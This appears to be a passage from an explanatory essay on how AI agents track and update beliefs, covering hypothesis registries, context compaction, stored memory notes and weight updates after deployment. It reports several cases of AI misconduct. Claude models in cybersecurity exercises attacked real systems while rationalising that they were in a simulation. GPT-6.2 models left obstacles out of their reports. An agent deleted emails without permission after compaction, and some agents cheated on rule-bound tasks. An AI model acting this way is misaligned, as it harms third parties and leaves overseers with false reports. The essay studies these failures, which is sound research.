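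Their own system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, adds the missing record by having the agent enter each hypothesis in a registry with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a computation, it must also certify that the result is sound. The software lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, the agent proposed that a textbook electronic effect explained how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of oxides. It started this hypothesis at 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. A revised version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18.

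However, the agent chooses these numbers itself and judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that began above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high figures only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too weakly. They compared the agents' steps, not the accuracy of their conclusions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the record led to better science.

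Having a registry also does not guarantee that a model will use it. When the older GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5.5, the agent in one of three runs entered three hypotheses and ran its computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Predictions before experiments

Two systems from the autumn of 2026 go further and make the agent commit itself before it sees a result. The first, *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), expresses each hypothesis as a structural causal model, a set of equations for which quantities affect which others and how. It keeps several models at once, records what each one predicts, and looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most, because any result will count against some of them. Afterwards the language model describes the pattern in the errors and edits the equations, and the system rejects any revision that conflicts with earlier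 results.

In one simulated world, the system's early hypothesis was that attraction falls in proportion to distance. This predicted too strong a pull at medium range, so by round 30 the system had added a factor that weakens the force as distance grows. By round 59 it had also corrected the errors at very short range, and its equations matched the hidden law.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 22 such worlds, each with unfamiliar laws of physics.

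| Model | Explanation score, standard agent | Explanation score, EvoSCM | Solved in one attempt, standard agent | Solved in one attempt, EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 65.3% | 1.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 75.1% | 7.3% | 56.4% |

GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM did better than GPT-5.5 without it, so here the scaffold made more difference than the newer model. EvoSCM also helped outside physics. In a task about which genes regulate which others, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 18.5% of the networks exactly without it and 77.0% with it.

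Scaffolds can therefore matter a lot, although most may not. Zhao and colleagues also added four other methods to the same physics agent, including one that rewrites its prompts and one that stores lessons from past reasoning. All four lowered the explanation score with both models.

Tests of EvoSCM with parts removed help explain its success. With GPT-5.5, the explanation score fell from 75.1% to 48.2% when the hypotheses were ordinary text instead of equations, slightly below the standard agent's score. Choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47.5%, and keeping only one hypothesis lowered it to 63.3%. Writing hypotheses down was evidently not enough, because a loosely worded hypothesis can fit almost any result, whereas an equation gives a definite number that an experiment can contradict.

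The second system, described in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), learns rules of the form "under condition C, action A has effect Y". The agent predicts the outcome of each action, and when it is wrong, the system proposes rules that might explain what happened. If the system runs an experiment to test a rule, it first specifies which outcomes would count for and against that rule. The observation that prompted a rule is never enough to establish it. A rule may guide the agent only after separate episodes and tests support it, and counterexamples can narrow or remove it.

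One task in a text game was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. An agent without learned rules, holding the mug at a counter, predicted that a command to cool it with the fridge would work. The game replied that nothing had happened, and the agent failed to complete the task within the limit of 50 decisions. The agent with EvoBelief had already learned from earlier experience with a loaf of bread and a lettuce that it must stand at the open fridge to cool an object, and it finished the task in ten decisions.

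Across 134 tasks in this game, EvoBelief raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. Its advantage shrank when all the agents could also look back at their past actions. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief then reached 76.9% and the best competing method reached 72.4%.

In a harder game, the key that opened the door changed halfway through without any announcement. Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief on streams of episodes they had held back from development. It solved 69.6%, compared with 1.3% for the same agent without learned rules. When they removed its ability to run experiments, leaving it only the evidence that turned up during ordinary play, it did no better than the model's original assumptions allowed.

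These results come from simulations that have a hidden rule to find and return clear answers, so they favour systems built around testing. A real laboratory is noisier, and its experiments cost more. The language model also still matters. When Zhao and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.6 causal equations it had developed itself, its explanation score was 48.9%, compared with 74.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol had developed the equations.

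The conclusion that scaffolds cannot fix how agents reason is therefore too strong, at least for tasks like these. The finding that agents seldom test and revise their beliefs systematically unless required to has held up better, although there is little evidence from newer models.

### A belief that absorbed every result

Deployed models have shown similar failures outside research benchmarks. In 2026, Claude models reached real outside systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined how three of the models handled the evidence that their surroundings were real.

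Claude Mythos 5 saw a lot of such evidence. Anthropic later showed each tool result to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the conversation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the exercise, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation. It once wrote that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was again fairly confident that everything was simulated.

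The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the failure. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the figure for the exercise counts only the model's unprompted remarks. The copies also weren't given the instruction that there was no internet access, and that instruction deserved some weight. But the model did take a view on most of the results, and was usually wrong.

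It did this by assuming a more elaborate simulation whenever it needed to. When it found many real web domains, it concluded that the simulated internet was very detailed. When outside security companies reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted characters. As with Gemini, which took its search results to be simulated, no further page could count as evidence against a perfect simulation.

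Such a hypothesis should start with a very low probability, because somebody would have had to copy much of the internet for a single exercise. A cruder simulation is more plausible, but it would have gaps that a model could look for, and Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests for them.

Its stated confidence also changed when the evidence did not. Anthropic paused copies of the transcript and questioned the model. At one point it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In the cases where the model had admitted some possibility of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked why it was continuing, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

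Evidence sometimes changed what the model said without changing what it did. Anthropic edited the transcript to add signs of the real internet just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before. A test that looked only at the model's statements would have recorded this as a successful update. The model abandoned the plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

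The second model, an internal research model of similar ability, did run tests, spending about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet it had reached was real. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but the model thought one reply had arrived too quickly to come from a distant server. It classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each item alone classified 66% that way. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

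The model could recognise its mistake when someone pointed it out. When asked whether it had judged the two kinds of evidence by different standards, it at least partly agreed every time, and it changed its conclusion in 28% of its answers. A trained tendency to finish the task may have biased its judgement. When Anthropic added an instruction that allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

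Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional one. The model almost never questioned or tested that assumption. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often, so it could update its belief about permission when given evidence it had not looked for.

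In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to act as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. One of its tools translates a model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool's output included signs that the environment was real. The output can contain made-up details, so this is weak evidence, but it leaves open whether the model failed to update its belief or updated it without saying so.

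In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which supports Ríos-García and colleagues' view that training should target how a model reasons as well as what it answers.

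### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent can also use a result properly and then fail to mention it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. The highlights of the models' system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describe these as "known obstacles", meaning that the models had come across the problems but did not report them.

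Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up the sales for October and November, and the November file is missing. An agent that reads the error message and still treats its total as covering both months has failed to update. Another agent might read the message, use the previous year's November figures instead, and present the total without comment. This agent correctly believes the file is missing, since it would not otherwise have looked for a substitute. But it failed to report the substitution, so the manager now holds a false belief that the agent does not share.

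The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to report obstacles works best when the model has already noticed them. It would do less for Mythos 5, which needed to look for evidence against its own explanation.

The manager cannot use the reports to tell the two agents apart, because both give a total and neither mentions the file. Both agents' tool-call records contain the error message, but only one contains a search for last year's figures.

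## Long conversations, stored notes and what survives a session

An error message about a missing file affects an agent's work only while the message is in the agent's context. During a long job, later messages may push it out, and when the job ends, the rest of the context is lost unless software saves some of it.

### When the context fills up

The simplest way to make room is truncation, where software drops the oldest messages. If a user pastes in the report about Andy Burnham at the start of a very long conversation, the model may go back to naming Keir Starmer once the software drops the report, although nobody has offered any evidence for him. Some systems delete only old tool results and leave a placeholder to show that the tool ran.

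Most agents now use summaries instead, a method called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. When the conversation passes a certain length, the software sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary. The summary replaces the conversation, and the agent continues from it. On a long job this happens many times, and each summary builds on the one before. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

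*KVMem* (2026) states the basic problem formally. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, there can be two different histories with

C(H₁) = C(H₂)

One history might contain a genuine news report about Burnham and the other a forged one, while both summaries include only the claim that Burnham is prime minister. From then on, the model assigns the same probabilities in both cases. It cannot tell from the summary whether the source was reliable, so it would have to look the fact up again.

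*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared these methods on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of the tasks with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% when the software kept only recent messages. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so Min and Chen set the context limit far lower than a real product would.

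Summaries can also add things that never happened. Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in summaries from a widely used agent and had another model check whether each could be traced to a tool result or an earlier summary. Only 3.4% of the entries for names and other identifiers lacked a source, compared with 67.7% of those listing work still to do. Plans don't need sources the way facts do, but the agent reads both in the same summary and may treat both as settled. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure came from an action that followed a particular summary entry, and tool results supported only four of those entries. Removing entries without a source made the agents more reliable with both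 models tested.

### Instructions that disappear

Losing an instruction can be more serious than losing a fact. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. When a message told it to continue afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. In effect, the agent had gone from believing it lacked permission to believing it had permission, though no evidence had prompted the change. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions to 13.

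Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When separate software extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much higher survival rate of 81% in 44 real coding sessions. The rates may differ partly because of the models, and partly because the 17% figure is for instructions inserted into long, unrelated conversations. In the real sessions, summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

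In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Once a rule is missing from one summary, the model has no source to restore it from when it writes the next. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents that cheated had started doing so before the first summary, so the missing rules did not cause the cheating.

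Test scores barely reflect these losses. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to performance. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, likewise report that leading models lose little or no accuracy with frequent compaction, and that agents can still do software tasks even when they take only one action per context. Salle and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because the goal in such tests is fixed and the agent's work is saved on disk. The agent can reread its files to recover most of what a summary leaves out, but it cannot recover something a user said only once that way.

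### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Text kept in the context can change a model's answers without giving it good reason to change them. Geng and colleagues measured this by asking models the same questions before and after a long task. They recorded stated beliefs as a choice between two opposing positions and as a rating from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a practical task with tools that implied different positions. For example, a model with a view on veganism might have to choose a restaurant.

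Some tasks were designed to change the model's views. In debates, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion tasks, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another, using factual information, social norms, shared values, empathy or the views of high-status people. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another refused on safety grounds.

The other tasks had no persuasive purpose. Models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, or researched the same topics on the web. Geng and colleagues asked the models 51 political survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and abortion, before and after each task and compared the answers. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for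 arguments based on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
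| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Deliberate persuasion generally had larger effects than reading or research, but the two groups of tasks used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Research probably changed stated beliefs less than reading because the research agent collected short extracts instead of whole books. Reading usually moved a model towards the politics of the text.

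Changes in what the models said only loosely matched changes in what they did. Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position far more often than its behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, whereas behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The totals don't show whether a model that changed its answer to a question also changed its action on that question.

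Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant information caused the political shifts. They hid the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, and Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83 to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that overall framing matters more than specific information. That is possible, but a long book has thousands of sentences, so most of its argument was still there. When Grok 4 read only the most relevant sentences from those texts, it changed its answer in 77 to 90% of cases, so the relevant information may also have been enough.

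A shift of this kind isn't necessarily an update on evidence. In a debate, the experimenters assign the sides. If the other model would have argued just as well for the opposite position, the fact that it argues for this one isn't evidence that this one is right. Its arguments may still contain useful facts, but a careful listener would allow for those it left out.

The martingale property gives a more general test. A reader who knows that a book is conservative or progressive should already have allowed for what it is likely to say. Only surprises, such as an unexpectedly strong argument, should then change the reader's views, and on average those changes should not favour the book's side. If conservative books predictably move a reader to the right and progressive books to the left, that suggests the reader has failed to allow for how the text was chosen. Many of the questions were also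 about values, where no later fact could show whether a model had moved closer to the truth.

### Notes that outlast the session

To retain an update after a session, a system has to write it down somewhere. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 blog post, describes a common arrangement. At the end of a task, the model writes short "memories", such as a company's preference for communicating in German, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. Software puts the memories into the context of every later session and leaves the documentation on disk, where the model can search it. One example in the post is a short file called Claude.md, which every new coding agent receives when it starts. Claude and ChatGPT also save memories about their users.

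An update can be lost at any point in this process. The model may not write it down, or may write the conclusion without the reason for it. It may later merge the note with others and lose the conditions under which it was true. If the collection is too large to load in full, software searches it much as it would a set of web pages, and can return an old note because it matches the question well. The model may also ignore a relevant note or apply an irrelevant one. The author finds that Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up stored notes where they don't belong.

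### When the facts change

A note can be accurate when written and become false later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this without being told directly. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The model should then stop planning bicycle commutes. The test included 400 such cases, placed within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation.

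Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% of answers correct, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. The wording of the question made a large difference. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as the user's home city, Gemini identified the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but disputed the old fact in only 30% if the question assumed it still held.

Some cases are more ambiguous than the scoring implies. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. A holiday would explain this equally well. But such ambiguity is unlikely to explain the drop from 92% to 30%, because both scores came from the same cases.

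Dedicated memory software did not solve the problem. The best existing system, LightMem, retrieved the three stored entries most similar to each new piece of information. The outdated entry was among them 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a system that checks which old entries are still valid whenever new information arrives. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a much older model, from 8.7% to 68%.

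Leaving an old note beside its correction can cause errors even if the system finds both. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the outdated statement was absent. When it was included in place of an irrelevant statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the 7-billion-weight model and 87.8% for the newer 14-billion-weight one. The outdated statements often matched real facts and the corrections were invented, so the models' training may have biased them toward the old answers.

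Dates can help a model choose between notes if they are correct. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small models a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note listing Room A. The largest model, Qwen3 8B, always ignored the plain note, but followed it in up to 100% of cases when the experimenters made it look newer than the calendar entry. Relying on the later date is sensible, so the software should record when a note was written rather than let the model supply the date.

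### How a wrong note spreads

Other notes are wrong from the start. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers inserted false values into the memory of a system built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of these values remained. The false values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. When asked to find the fault without being told that the answer was wrong, the model reported no error in two thirds of the cases because the answer matched the record.

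Deleting a bad note may not restore an agent's performance. In *StateWise* (2026), removing a corrupted record made agents' actions less harmful but left performance far below what it was with a correct record, because the agents still needed the information. A mistake can also persist after the note that introduced it is gone. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a stored rule influences an agent's actions, those actions are recorded, and the model later derives the same faulty rule from the records. The evidence for this cycle is only a correlation between earlier and later rules. In all four of the paper's comparisons, agents that used the advice they derived from past tasks once and then discarded it did better than agents that saved it. Their success rate was 54.7% versus 26.7% in one comparison and 96% versus 92.7% in another.

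Even notes based on correct information can get worse as a model rewrites them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, gave it the correct solutions and had it revise its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated revision caused the decline. In a separate test, agents that rewrote their notes scored 43.2%, those that could only add and delete notes scored 64%, and those that kept the original records scored 76.6%.

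Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own notes, its accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48% by the 400th step. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, so it ended up less accurate than with no notes.

### A fault with the wrong cause

Suppose the library's software emails reminders to borrowers at 2 a.m. every night. On 1 March 2026 the job times out. An agent suspects an overloaded mail server, restarts the job at 2.40, and it works. The agent writes, "Reminders fail when the mail server is overloaded. Restart the job." The job had actually timed out because a weekly backup locked the database until 2.30.

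The job fails again on 8 March. A new session reads the note, restarts the job successfully and adds "confirmed". After a third failure on 15 March, another session shortens the notes to "Known issue: mail server overload". When a later agent is asked how to improve the system, it recommends a bigger mail server.

Nothing has confirmed the diagnosis, because a restart at 2.40 would work whether the cause was the mail server or the backup. If the first agent thought the mail server was 60% likely to be the cause and the backup 40%, those probabilities should be unchanged after three successful restarts. An agent that wrongly treated each success as three times as likely under the mail server diagnosis would raise its probability from 60% to 98%.

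A better first note would keep the observation apart from the guess:

> 1 March 2026, 02:41. The job timed out at 02:04, and a restart at 02:40 worked. I suspect mail server overload (about 60%), but I haven't tested this or checked the server log.

If the next two sessions write similar entries, a later agent can see that all three failures happened early on a Sunday, which the shortened note would have hidden. It can also see which check nobody has made. It opens the mail server's log and finds a normal load at the time of each failure. If such a log has a 5% chance of appearing when the mail server is to blame and an 80% chance when the backup is, the probability of the first diagnosis falls to

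(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.09

The agent moves the backup to 5 a.m. and predicts that the reminders will go out at the first attempt on 22 March, and they do. It marks the old diagnosis as refuted and links it to the new entry, so that the next agent to see a timeout does not make the same guess. It also searches for other notes that relied on the diagnosis and finds the recommendation for a bigger mail server.

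### Notes as learning on the job

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes like these can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Its author illustrates this with invented numbers. A model has a context window of one million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

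The author expects that by then the company will have released a better model, with a longer context window, that can take over the notes and compress them. If most memories point to documentation on disk, 1,000 tokens a day might be enough, and the space would last 500 days.

The assumption about length is easier to defend, since windows of a million tokens already exist, but filling them is expensive. Belcak and colleagues estimate that for three open models, each new token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. This favours keeping memories short and putting longer material in files that the model opens only when it needs them.

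Note quality is a bigger difficulty. The author acknowledges that good notes are hard to write, because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and how that copy will interpret the note. The plan also relies on each new model to improve and compress the notes it inherits, but repeated rewriting made GPT-5.4's notes worse. Keeping the original records on disk would reduce the risk, since a later model could go back to them.

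The author suggests training models directly to write useful notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, which a fresh copy would then use on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well the copy did, with a penalty for long notes. The author had not tested the scheme and asked to hear from anyone who had. Some of the later tasks would also need to involve changed facts for the model to learn to correct its notes.

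## Changing the weights after deployment

Stored notes help a model only when software puts them back into its context. Developers can also choose not to keep the weights frozen. If they train the model further on news from after 20 July 2026, the weights change to make Andy Burnham's name a more likely output, and the model can give it in a new conversation without notes or search.

### Why developers freeze the weights

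One reason is that the same weights contribute to many answers, so a change that improves one answer can make others worse. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 magazine article from Transformer, explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that it still affects large language models.

Training also takes more computation and memory than running a model. The software works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the loss, and it stores several extra numbers per weight. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 1.1 terabytes, eight times the 140 GB needed to run it.

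A third reason is that one copy of the weights serves many people at once. If everyone's conversations changed that copy, one user's private information might turn up in another's answers, and anyone could try to teach the model something harmful. Giving each user a separate copy would avoid this but would require 140 GB per person.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces how many weights must be trained and stored for each version of a model. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows contain about 262,000 in total. A company can keep a separate pair of these matrices, called an adapter, for each customer and remove it without changing the original model. According to Transformer's article, this works for small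 changes but not for large new skills.

Developers and outside institutes test a particular set of weights, so their results apply to that version. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a trust problem, because before allowing them a team would need good answers on privacy, poisoned data, testing and how to undo a bad change.

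### Retraining and single-fact edits

Developers usually update a model by training it on newer text and releasing the result as a new version. They can start from the existing weights and mix in some older text to limit forgetting, as Transformer's article describes. The article's earlier claim that they must retrain on all the old material plus the new is an exaggeration.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested continued pretraining on six models from three families, using only text from after each model's knowledge cutoff. All three families gained new knowledge, with the largest gains in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 1B and limited gains in the Llama models. The gains remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

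Some researchers have tried to change one fact at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They scrambled the subject's name in the input, restored the original activations a few at a time, and noted which ones brought the right answer back. Activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, mattered most. They then treated a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which carries the fact. To install a new value v* for the key k*, they changed W to

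W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and is used to direct the change away from those keys so that it affects other facts as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues offered this as a way to study how models store facts, and they pointed out that an edit works in only one direction. Making a model complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham" may not change how it completes "Andy Burnham's job is", or its answers about Starmer's job. Someone also has to know the new fact before making the edit, because the method stores corrections but doesn't help the model find them.

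### Training on the current input

In test-time training, the system adjusts the weights while it handles a request. It computes a loss L on the text in the context, c, for example the loss used in pretraining, and then takes one or more gradient steps:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; c)

For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the direction and rate at which the loss would rise, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The step size η sets how far the weights move. The model then answers with θ′ instead of θ.

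As a simplified case, suppose a single weight z decides between two names, and the model gives Burnham a probability of σ(z), initially 2%. Each training step on a sentence that names Burnham, with learning rate η = 1, raises z by one minus the current probability. The first step raises the probability to 5%, and four more on the same sentence raise it to 12%, 25%, 42% and 56%.

Repeating a training step on the same sentence adds no new evidence, but it can change the weights further. The size of the change depends on the step size and the number of steps, whereas under Bayes' rule it would depend on the reliability of the source. Changing the weights therefore does not guarantee better updating than putting the same sentence in the context.

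Updating the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learned. In-place TTT, a recent method and one of eight that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares, restores the original weights after every input. The system keeps the answer but discards the updated weights, so the next conversation starts from the same weights as the last.

Other designs put the changeable weights in a separate part of the network. Google's Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni described in a 2024 paper of that name, adds a small memory network M to the main model. For each piece of text, the main model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to return v when given k. Leaving out a term that carries over momentum from earlier steps, the update is

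M′ = (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

Here M stands for the memory's weights, and α makes old contents fade. The weights change more when the memory's output is far from v, so surprising text affects them more than predictable text does. Sutton had complained that nothing surprises a deployed language model in a way that makes it adjust. This memory does adjust, although it still predicts text.

In November 2025 Google followed this with *Nested Learning*, which introduced Hope, a model whose blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks take in new material, while slow ones protect what the model already knew. In one experiment, a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost Manchu after learning Kalamang, but a version with three speeds kept nearly all of its Manchu. After training on that type of task,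 Hope also answered questions about facts scattered across ten million tokens with more than 90% accuracy.

The Hope models had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", and that people still have to prepare the data and decide which parts to update and when. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the approach would be enough. A company using such a memory would have to store a separate set of fast weights for every user or session, which brings back part of the sharing problem.

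### Models that write their own training data

Training on a single document often teaches a model little, because the document states each fact once and in one wording. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5 7B first rewrote a passage as a set of implications, then trained on them. The experimenters asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again, and used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of rewriting that led to better answers.

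| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The rewriting adds no outside information, so if the model misreads the passage, it will train on its own mistake. This experiment used questions with known answers as a check, and a deployed system would need a different check. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on later ones.

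The startup Engram wants to sell companies something similar. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe turning a team's documents and conversations into training data and storing the result in adapters, one set per team. Biderman claims that such a model can answer in 100 tokens what a leading model would need 100,000 tokens to look up and work out. He also admits that constantly changing facts are hard to put into weights, and he expects the models to keep using external tools for some information. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram's agents for the note-taking service Notion as still in development and its work on Microsoft 365 as a pilot.

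### Products that already learn from use

At least two widely used models have had their weights updated several times a day in response to what users did. Both are part of Cursor, a program for writing code. The first, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

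Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion could earn a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training for reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. The real formula also accounts for the length of a suggestion and later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

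The method needs data from the version it is training, because an older version's choices are a poor guide to what the new one would do. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected their responses before the next training step. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

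*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it has not become worse. The company could repeat this cycle as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

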